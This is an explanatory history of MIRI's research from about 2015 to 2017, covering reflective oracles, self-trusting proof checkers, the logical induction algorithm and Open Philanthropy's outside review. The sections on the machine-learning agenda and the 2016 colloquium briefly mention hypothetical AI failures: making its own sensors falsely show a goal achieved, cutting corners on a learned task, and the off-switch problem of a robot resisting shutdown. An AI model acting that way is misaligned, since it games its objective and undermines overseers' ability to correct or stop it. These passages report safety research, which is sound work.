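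Soares, who had become MIRI's director in 2015, called the first programme a "resounding success". According to a comment under CFAR's review of the year, this meant that it had caused at least one very talented person to become an AI alignment researcher who otherwise would not have. MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the programme. Bourgon says the workshops and the fellows programme together led directly to job offers for Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. But Bárász had attended the first workshop, in 2012, so his offer is poor evidence that the new formats were reaching new people.

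### Agents that can predict each other

Apart from logical induction, MIRI's most fruitful theoretical result of these years dealt with a problem that arises in the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. If the first is certain to play heads, the second will predict this and play tails. But the first would have predicted that and played tails too.

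Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, but it has to specify the players separately from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted agents that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of their surroundings, like rocks or clouds.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Theirs takes a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p. It answers the question "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" as follows:

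- if the probability is above p, it answers yes;
- if the probability is below p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents the liar paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle has broken no rule. The reflection principle of November 2012 avoided the paradox in a similar way, by leaving open the case where a probability exactly equals an endpoint. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys these rules for every program that is sure to finish with an output of 0 or 1.

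An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. If the environment contains another agent of the same kind, the program has to compute that agent's action. This doesn't start an endless regress, because the other agent's whole decision is a single call to the oracle.

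In Matching Pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and count heads as action 1. Under the formula, the first player asks whether q is above 1/2, and the second asks whether 1 − p is. If p were above 1/2, the second player would always play tails, so the first would too, making p zero. If p were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So p must be 1/2. The first player randomises only if q is also 1/2, which gives the standard solution of the game.

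More generally, agents like these always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that leads them to it. They therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike FairBot. In games with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Some oracles would send them both left and others both right, so drivers who consulted different oracles might crash. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) concedes that it is hard to justify assuming that every player uses the same oracle. However, some reflective oracles are at least limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach their answers through a series of guesses, though there may never be a way to tell how close a guess is.

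The oracles also helped to solve an older problem about learning in repeated games. A player who begins with a range of hypotheses about an opponent's strategy can learn to predict the opponent if the player gives the real strategy a positive probability, a "grain of truth". But the best response to a whole range of strategies usually lies outside the range, so two players who reason this way may each use a strategy the other never considered. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, lets the hypotheses include every strategy computable with a reflective oracle. The best response is then also computable with such an oracle, so it falls within the range. The 2025 paper extends the result to a much wider class of games, including ones whose rules the players have to learn.

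There is little evidence that a workshop produced the oracles. *Reflective Oracles* has three authors, all of whom attended a workshop in April 2013, but Fallenstein had already suggested a similar idea in comments on the November 2012 draft. Bourgon says only that the work began before 2015. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the grain of truth result. Fallenstein and Leike, who was at the Australian National University by 2015, both attended the Oxford workshop of 2013 and the decision theory workshop of June 2015. These meetings may well have made the collaboration possible, but the only evidence is the attendance lists.

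Taylor, working with Fallenstein and Christiano, showed that the oracles can't readily be used to define a probabilistic logic that reflects on itself, so the oracles did not repair the theory of November 2012.

### Self-trust in a proof checker

Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had also been at the Oxford workshop. He worked with HOL4, a program for higher-order logic (HOL) that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step. Kumar and others had already described HOL's rules inside HOL4 and proved there that the rules were sound. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar used this description to get statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ".

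By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove all such statements about itself without extra assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, of the kind set theorists call strongly inaccessible, and use it to build a model of the inner logic. If the inner logic proves φ, φ is true in every model of it, including this one. They construct the model so that its objects correspond to those outside, so φ must be true outside as well. Their software automatically proves the correspondence for each sentence it is given, except those that refer to the large set itself.

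One large set justifies only one round of trust, because the inner proof can't rely on the same assumption. To verify a system that may replace itself many times, they use a nested series of such sets. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it goes on to permit, will behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only after finding a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested sets implies Safe(t, v). Someone who assumes t + 1 nested sets can trust that proof and conclude that v is safe for t updates. Installing v is also an update, which brings the total to t + 1. Parametric polymorphism relies on this counting, which lets the new version reason about its own successor in the same way.

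Bourgon calls the result a partial solution to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It allows an infinite chain of systems to trust one another, provided that none can put off a task for ever. The working, computer-checked implementation was new, but the underlying method was not. According to MIRI (2016), Fallenstein had devised it in late 2012, before attending any of the workshops. The Oxford meeting may have brought the two authors together, but in their acknowledgements they thank a colleague and the reviewers and do not mention a workshop. They had not yet built a self-modifying system, and by August 2016 MIRI had learned more about the practical problems of implementation than about the theory.

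Eight people met from 1 to 3 April 2016 to study self-reference in proof software and in type theory. Kumar and Fallenstein attended, as did Jason Gross of MIT and Nathaniel Thomas of Stanford, who had both come to introductory workshops the year before. Jack Gallagher, a research intern, was working on a description of type theory within type theory. The participants had the right skills for the subject, and the meeting shows that the introductory workshops could supply participants for a more specialised one. But MIRI names no result from the meeting.

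### Why half the team turned to machine learning

In May 2016 Jessica Taylor announced that she, LaVictoire and Critch, half of MIRI's research team, would spend most of their time on a new programme for at least the next year. Agent foundations research made no assumption about how advanced AI would be built. But deep learning was progressing fast, and simple methods inspired by neural networks were proving powerful and general, so Taylor wanted to ask what would happen if such methods led to human-level AI (MIRI 2016).

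The programme had eight problems, mostly about systems that carry out limited tasks. For example, if a classifier has seen tanks only on cloudy days and other scenes only on sunny ones, how can it recognise that a tank in sunshine is ambiguous and ask for help? If a machine learns from a hundred examples how to make burritos, what will stop it from making tiny ones because they are cheaper? Another problem was how to give an AI the goal of putting a strawberry in a room, rather than making its own sensors falsely show one.

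Taylor also expected the new work to make collaboration easier, because it was more obviously connected to mainstream AI than logical uncertainty or MIRI's game theory was. She thanked Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, among others, for discussions. Both had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's direction in 2013. The programme was closer to what they had wanted, but MIRI still did not share their optimism. During its autumn fundraiser, MIRI described the programme as planning for a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which there was little time left and AI was no better understood than deep learning was then. The other half of the team continued with agent foundations.

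### The colloquium and the last workshops

MIRI also began to hold larger meetings. Ten of its members flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop at FHI, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*. The two organisations then ran a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley, with 17 talks and four workshops. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, though usually only about 15 on a given day. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists speakers such as Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Bart Selman of Cornell, all much more senior than most of the 2013 visitors.

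The workshops covered transparency, robustness, specifying preferences, and situations with several agents. Each opened with short talks, after which participants chose topics and split into small groups. The workshop on preferences drew the most interest. One talk that week was about the off-switch problem that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had struggled to state three years earlier. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, from Russell's group, modelled the switch as a game in which the robot is unsure what the human wants. If the human acts rationally, the robot has reason to let the human turn it off, because it can learn something about its goal from the human's decision. MIRI had long promoted the problem, but this version came from a university group using its own methods.

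The colloquium also started some practical work. Evans, Stuart Armstrong and others helped write small environments for testing learning systems, for example on whether a system lets people interrupt it. Participants said the event needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make future ones shorter and more focused.

MIRI went back to three-day workshops in August. According to its *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016), the first was for staff and long-time collaborators, and only two of the nine participants were not on staff. They worked on decision theory, particularly logical counterfactuals, a problem still unsolved after the summer of 2015. Thirteen people, most of them veterans, met in November. Their topics included what happens when an agent using one decision theory rewrites itself to use another.

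The other three workshops, in August, October and December, were on machine learning. Participants worked on problems from Taylor's list, such as how to limit an AI's side effects and how to get it to pursue a goal without going to extremes. Eight people from outside the staff came to the first, including Hadfield-Menell and Victoria Krakovna of Harvard, who had attended an introductory workshop on decision theory. Three came to the second and five to the third. In all, 14 different outsiders came to the machine learning workshops, and seven of them had been to an earlier MIRI workshop on logic or decision theory.

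## 2014 to 2016: the path to logical induction

While half of MIRI's team turned to machine learning, the agent foundations programme produced its best-known result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., September 2016) described a program that gives a probability to every mathematical statement and improves these probabilities as proofs arrive. The program deals with both of the workshops' old problems about belief: how to judge the likelihood of unproved statements and how to reason about one's own probabilities.

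The paper begins with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and thinking won't tell us how the coin landed. Or the computer may be calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we could work out by thinking alone. Probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so anyone who follows the rules must be as sure that the digit is even as that 1+1=2.

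In a 2014 report for MIRI, Paul Christiano suggested relaxing this rule, as Hacking had in 1967, so that it applies only once someone has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what to believe before there is a proof, when we may only suspect a connection.

### The Benford test

Statistics is one place to look for an answer. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2015) proposed a test that any quick method of assigning probabilities ought to pass. It uses a sequence of numbers that grows very fast. The first is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in the tower. Probably nobody will ever know the third number's first digit, so the method has to estimate how likely it is to be a 1.

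All the numbers in the series are powers of 3. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1, and in the long run the share is log₁₀2, or about 30.1%. A number begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀2, and for successive powers of 3 these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is a case of Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. Unless the fast-growing series has some pattern that a quick calculation could find, 30.1% is the only reasonable probability to give that one of its numbers begins with a 1. A method passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to "the nth number begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀2 as n grows.

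A program could pass the original test just by having 0.301 written into it. The generalised test therefore covers every sequence of statements that no fast program can distinguish from the tosses of a biased coin. If a fast program selects some of the statements without access to their truth values, about the same fraction p of them must be true as in the whole sequence. Among the first m statements selected, the fraction may differ from p by at most c × k × √(log log m) / √m, where k is the program's length in bits and c is a constant. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that a few will select statements whose fraction is far from p by chance.

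The algorithm that passes this test chooses a probability by checking how often related statements have turned out to be true. Suppose it is considering the probability 0.30 for the statement that the thousandth number begins with a 1. It tests 0.30 against any class of statements that includes this one, such as the even-numbered cases. For each such class, it looks for a second, simple class, such as all statements about the series, and checks how many of the settled statements in both classes are true. If about 30% of them are, 0.30 passes for that first class. The algorithm returns the probability that holds up best against every such class. Nobody could run it on this example, since even the third case is out of reach, but the test concerns only behavior in the limit.

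The paper ends with two open questions. The first is whether a method can pass the generalised test and also settle on a definite probability for every sentence, including those the axioms neither prove nor refute. The second is whether these final probabilities can be coherent in the sense used in November 2012.

### A walk to work

Scott Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd were at the University of California, Los Angeles, and their co-author Abram Demski was at the University of Southern California, in the same city. *Logical Induction* thanks MIRI's local group in Los Angeles for its contributions, so the Benford test was probably that group's work. Garrabrant and Lloyd had attended MIRI's May 2015 workshop, but it was on decision theory.

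MIRI made Garrabrant a paid associate in 2015 and hired him full-time that December. Around the turn of the year, according to Malo Bourgon, the researchers divided logical uncertainty into two subproblems. One was to make probabilities respect known relationships between statements. If a program can't output both 3 and 7, for example, the probabilities of those outputs should total at most 1, even before anyone can run it. The other was to make probabilities reflect observed regularities, as in the Benford test. MIRI had an algorithm for each, but the two approaches seemed incompatible.

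Garrabrant found a way to combine them in 2016. The only detail about the moment of discovery comes from a public question session that October, when Bourgon mentioned that Garrabrant "came up with logical induction on his walk to work" (MIRI 2016). Bourgon was explaining why he put little weight on the hours that researchers logged. In the same session, Nate Soares recalled that a year earlier he had listed five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought Garrabrant had now made such progress on two, and maybe three.

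The main idea came from a full-time researcher, and a local group's earlier work had helped lead to it. The workshops contributed mostly people. They had helped bring Garrabrant to MIRI, and at least four of the paper's five authors had attended one. Sam Eisenstat, whom the authors thank for comments and discussions, had taken part in both a local group and a workshop. The authors also thank the attendees of the summer fellows programme and of three local or online groups, but not those of any research workshop. One workshop result, Will Sawin's theorem of July 2013, did shape the paper by showing the authors which of their demands they would have to give up.

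### A market in mathematical statements

The paper's main criterion relaxes a requirement from an old argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability, because a bookie can sell a Dutch book to anyone whose beliefs don't. This requirement is too strict for beliefs about mathematics, because a bookie who knows a theorem that you don't can sell you a losing bet, so you are safe only if you know every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against bookies who calculate efficiently, and they allow the reasoner to lose some money to them, as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

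"Logical Induction" begins with a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner sets a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.

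The bookies are programs called traders. On day n, a trader produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices. The time this takes can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch suddenly from buying to selling when a price passes 60 cents.

Most shares have no settled value on a given day, so a trader's net worth is calculated separately for each way of calling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if a program can compute them and no efficient trader exploits the market.

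Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process outputs this theorem on day 4. A trader buys one share every day.

| After day | Total spent | Lowest possible profit | Highest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | $1.50 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $1.50, and from day 4 its profit grows by 50 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market. If the price had risen to $1 on day 1,000, the profit would have stopped just short of $500 and the trader would not have exploited the market. Only mistakes that persist or keep coming back violate the criterion. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if you set every price to zero on day 23.

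A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. A trader that can keep buying at those prices exploits the market without knowing what either sentence means.

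### How to set the prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and the prices have to withstand all of them. The paper's algorithm achieves this in four steps.

1. List the traders. Go through every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, run the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it produces a valid order in that time, use the order, and otherwise count it as no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
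2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b dollars, and shrink its trades whenever they could push its losses past b. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget will trade exactly as the original does.
3. Combine the copies into one "trading firm". Multiply the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and let trader k start on day k so that each day's calculation is finite.
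4. Set the day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing.

The firm can lose at most $2, because the weighted budgets add up to (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …), which is 1 × 2. If one of the copies made unlimited profits, the firm would too, since it gets a fixed fraction of those profits and the other copies can't lose more than $2 between them. So prices that limit the firm's profits also limit every efficient trader's profits.

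The last step uses the fact that every continuous function from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself. This is Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Kakutani's theorem, used in November 2012, generalises it. Here, the function takes any prices for the sentences the firm trades that day. To each price it adds the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then replaces any result above 1 by 1 and any below 0 by 0. For example, if the firm trades one sentence and buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p, the function moves every price to 0.6, where the firm buys nothing.

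By Brouwer's theorem, some set of prices doesn't move. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and neither trade can make a profit. The computer then searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, the firm can gain at most $1.

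Without continuity this could fail. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

### What the prices learn

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a method of reasoning about unproved mathematics. It presents an algorithm designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proves that ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

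For example, every price converges. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. It would hold at most one share at a time to limit its possible losses. The final prices are also coherent, so they answer the two questions at the end of the Benford paper, though in a slightly different setting.

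The main advantage of logical induction over Demski's 2012 prior, which was also coherent in the limit, is how much it learns along the way. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though PA can't prove this in general. For any particular input, running the program gives a proof in PA, but this might take 10 days for the first input, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Even so, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements at a discount, wait for each proof and reinvest the money. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

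The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also eventually total about $1, long before anyone knows which is true. If no efficient method predicts the outputs, each price approaches the fraction of such statements that are true. For example, take a sequence of digits of π that are too remote to calculate in time. If they have no pattern an efficient trader could use, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

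The prices are well calibrated in a limited sense. About 80% of the statements priced at about 80 cents are true, provided that the proportion of true ones converges. That proportion may never converge. Suppose one distant digit of π decides whether the first statement is true, another decides the next ten, another the next hundred, and another the next thousand. Fifty cents is a sensible price for each statement, but at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 must be all true or all false, so a good reasoner will look badly calibrated for long stretches.

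Finally, a sentence that the axioms can't settle never ends up with a probability of 0 or 1. If its price were falling to zero, a trader with one dollar could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. Because the axioms can't refute the sentence, the trader's possible winnings would have no limit.

### The problems of 2012 and 2013 again

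The theory of November 2012 could describe its own probabilities almost exactly, but no program could compute it. A logical inductor is a program, so PA can express statements about its prices. For each day n, take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents", a dated version of the sentence W from the first workshop. As n grows, its price on day n approaches 30 cents, the value W had. If the price were clearly below 30 cents, traders would buy the sentence because it would be true, and if the price were clearly above, they would sell because it would be false. The price ends up so close to 30 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The gap is an ordinary number that shrinks towards zero, rather than an infinitesimal as in 2012.

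The paper also proves a kind of self-trust. Roughly, supposing that it will later consider φ at least 95% likely, a logical inductor now assigns φ a probability of at least about 95%. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot have the corresponding trust in its own proofs. Paradoxical sentences require an exception. Let φ be the sentence "tomorrow's price for φ will be below 50 cents". If tomorrow's price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so it would be a mistake to defer to that price. The theorem allows for this with a condition that takes effect gradually around the threshold instead of all at once.

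Logical induction was a real advance on the Löbian obstacle but did not fully resolve it. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that removing the obstacle would take a computable version of the probabilistic theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Logical induction comes close to supplying the computable version, but it doesn't supply the example because a logical inductor doesn't make decisions.

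Sawin had proved that a computable method has problems if it is designed to become certain of every true Π₁ statement, meaning every true claim about all whole numbers that a computer can check case by case. A logical inductor does not become certain of all of them. The consistency of PA is a Π₁ statement that PA can't prove, so its final probability is strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor is almost certain by day n, for large n, that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. Giving up certainty that PA is consistent seems a good tradeoff, since an agent only ever has to rely on finite proofs.

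The 90% puzzle of December 2013 is harder to judge. Demski's prior gave certain cases too low a probability because they had short descriptions. Efficient traders would remove a bias like that from a logical inductor's prices by buying the underpriced cases and profiting when they turned out to be true. But in the puzzle, the mathematician learns only that 90% of the cases are true and never sees any of them settled, so there is no feedback to learn from. The theorem about frequencies solves a related problem that is probably more common in practice.

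### Slow, unsteerable and puzzled by the impossible

The algorithm is impractical as it stands because it runs an ever-growing collection of traders and then finds prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a definite running time, which would depend on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

For any logical inductor, however fast, no computable rule can bound how long a theorem's price takes to get close to $1. If there were such a rule, you could search for a proof of any sentence while watching its price. If the sentence were a theorem, you would eventually find the proof. If it weren't, its price would approach a limit below $1, so it would eventually be lower than the rule allows for a theorem, and you would know that there was no proof. This would let you decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible for a theory like PA.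 The paper's claim that prices become accurate "in a timely manner" means that they are right by day n for large enough n, and the wait before n is large enough may be enormous.

There is also no way to make a logical inductor focus on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it has no method for choosing which question to work on next.

The last limit is that logical induction left open the problem of logical counterfactuals, which Garrabrant and Eisenstat had worked on at the May 2015 workshop. For example, a mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have described certain unusual elliptic curves. By 1994 the theorem had been proved, and in strict logic anything follows from its being false, but the 1993 answer is clearly better. A logical inductor has to give weight to both possibilities until a proof appears, so it may give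 sensible answers of this kind, but there was no guarantee that it would.

### What mathematicians made of it

On 19 September 2016, Qiaochu Yuan introduced the paper to readers of the *n-Category Café*, a group blog on mathematics and philosophy, in a post titled *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016). Yuan pointed out that mathematicians already give probabilities to statements that are simply true or false. Before doing any calculation, they will say that a number N has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. They also have opinions about famous open conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Yuan hoped that logical induction might explain the role of informal probabilistic arguments, such as Boklan and Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond those known.

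David Corfield, who had written a chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, made the most searching comments. He wanted to know where a mathematician's reasonable confidence in a conjecture comes from, and thought much of it came from analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers by treating (sin x)/x as though it were a polynomial, long before a theorem justified this.

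Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor detects any analogy that an efficient program can detect. If two sequences of hard statements usually agree, with the nth statement in one true when the nth in the other is, the prices will come to reflect it. Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies could take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making good guesses, an efficient trader could presumably use it too, and the prices would end up at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

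That claim is strong in theory but weak in practice, because although the list includes a trader with Euler's insight, the algorithm finds it by trying every program in turn. Corfield was asking how to recognise a promising analogy, which this search doesn't explain. Yuan thought Corfield's question belonged more to cognitive science, since the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

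Corfield also gave an example of how a known fact can support a new theory, another problem that the paper only partly solves. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that at zero height, your formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Logical inductors can learn from old facts in this way, but they come up with new theories only by trying every efficient method of finding patterns.

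The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog also discussed the paper, and according to MIRI he thought it important and theoretically interesting. When MIRI (2016) mentioned the two blogs in its autumn fundraising appeal, a commenter objected that the people writing about the paper were already within MIRI's sphere of influence. The objection was largely fair, since Yuan had attended the workshops of April 2013 and May 2014, and "Logical Induction" thanks Aaronson for comments and says that his work on computational complexity partly inspired its approach. Corfield and Shulman are better evidence that the paper interested people outside MIRI's circle, though Shulman said he had not yet read how the algorithm worked. As with Timothy Gowers in 2013, a blog comment shows little more than curiosity.

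### After the paper

MIRI had put a lot of work into the presentation. The paper is well over a hundred pages long, most of them proofs, and Soares said in October 2016 that MIRI could have got away with writing less and writing it faster. The authors were also submitting it to journals. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account by the same five people. Its title replaces MIRI's term, "logical uncertainty", with a phrase closer to the one philosophers use for the problem of reasoners who don't know everything that follows from their beliefs.

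"Logical Induction" suggests a practical experiment in which someone would choose a narrow subject, use a small set of very fast traders, find approximate prices by standard numerical methods and see whether the result respects logical patterns. The paper also predicts that the theory will be useful in game theory and economics, where models often assume that people know all the consequences of their beliefs.

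MIRI's researchers mostly applied logical induction to their own earlier problems, such as cooperation between programs and trust in successors. According to the notes that followed Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's 2025 paper, trust remains difficult because an agent's errors about its later choices would have to shrink at a similar pace in every situation where it might rewrite itself. The 2016 theorems guarantee that a logical inductor's errors shrink along any sequence of questions that a program can generate quickly, but they don't guarantee a similar pace across different sequences.

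## 2016 and 2017: outside reviewers judge the results

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project commissioned outside experts to judge MIRI's mathematics, the first time a funder had done so. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013. The project was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead.

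People debating this decision often conflated three questions: whether the mathematics was sound and new, whether it would help make AI safe, and whether it was worth the money and time. The evidence is much better on the first than on the other two.

### Five results from eighteen months

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result. The table shows how each is connected to a workshop.

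| Work | Subject | Link to a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL | Self-trust in a proof checker | Both authors attended the Oxford meeting of 2013, but Fallenstein had the method before any workshop |
| Vadim Kosoy's draft "Optimal Predictors" | Estimating the answers to hard computations | None reported in the reviews or replies |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relationships | All four authors had attended workshops |
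| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predicting computations whose results arrive later and later | All three authors had attended workshops |
| Logical induction | Doing both of the last two jobs at once | Will Sawin's theorem of July 2013 influenced it |

None of the five came directly from a workshop. Open Philanthropy wanted recent work, preferably by newer staff, and it avoided papers by Paul Christiano because he was one of its advisers. These criteria excluded the results that did come directly from workshops: the reflection principle of November 2012, the cooperating programs of April 2013 and the reflective oracles. The review therefore tests the workshops only indirectly, through some participants' later work.

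The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher on neural networks. Two of them reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student, though it found only one outsider qualified to review the HOL paper. Logical induction had no outside reviewer, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed a presentation of it instead. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered.

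The advisers were hardly strangers to MIRI. Christiano had supplied the main idea of the first workshop, and Steinhardt had attended the second.

### Was the mathematics sound and new?

The HOL paper did best in outside review. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), its reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, no one had built such a tower of self-trust in a general-purpose proof system before. But the project apparently still lacked the checker inside HOL that a self-updating program would need.

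"Inductive Coherence" got less favorable reviews. One outside reviewer thought its theorems seemed correct but could not see why its requirements were the right ones. The algorithm took time doubly exponential in the length of the run, and someone who had to stop it early probably could not tell how close its answer was to the final one. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

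The paper on delays had gaps in its main proof. The proof compares two forecasters on a series of test cases and requires each case to be unpredictable from the earlier ones. But its definitions used the length of the whole series, which depended partly on later outcomes, so they might leak information about the future. The proof also applied a bound for fixed targets to a random one. If the target is whatever the score turns out to be, for example, the score reaches it with probability 1, even if its chance of reaching any fixed target is small.

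The reviewer who found these gaps suspected they could be repaired with considerable effort. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Before the reviews, Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

The same reviewer also asked why the paper had ignored the simplest standard method, which gives each forecaster more weight the better it has done so far. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper, where each of a series of fair coins decides a long run of outcomes. After a run of heads, the method becomes almost certain of heads, even though a new coin decides the next run. This was a good answer, but it should have been in the paper.

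The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed about how new it was. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, but the other listed several papers on delayed feedback and said MIRI had wrongly described one of them as requiring bounded delays. They also disagreed about its difficulty. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two.

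Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the HOL paper and Kosoy's draft, on which opinions were very mixed. It compared the work as a whole to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

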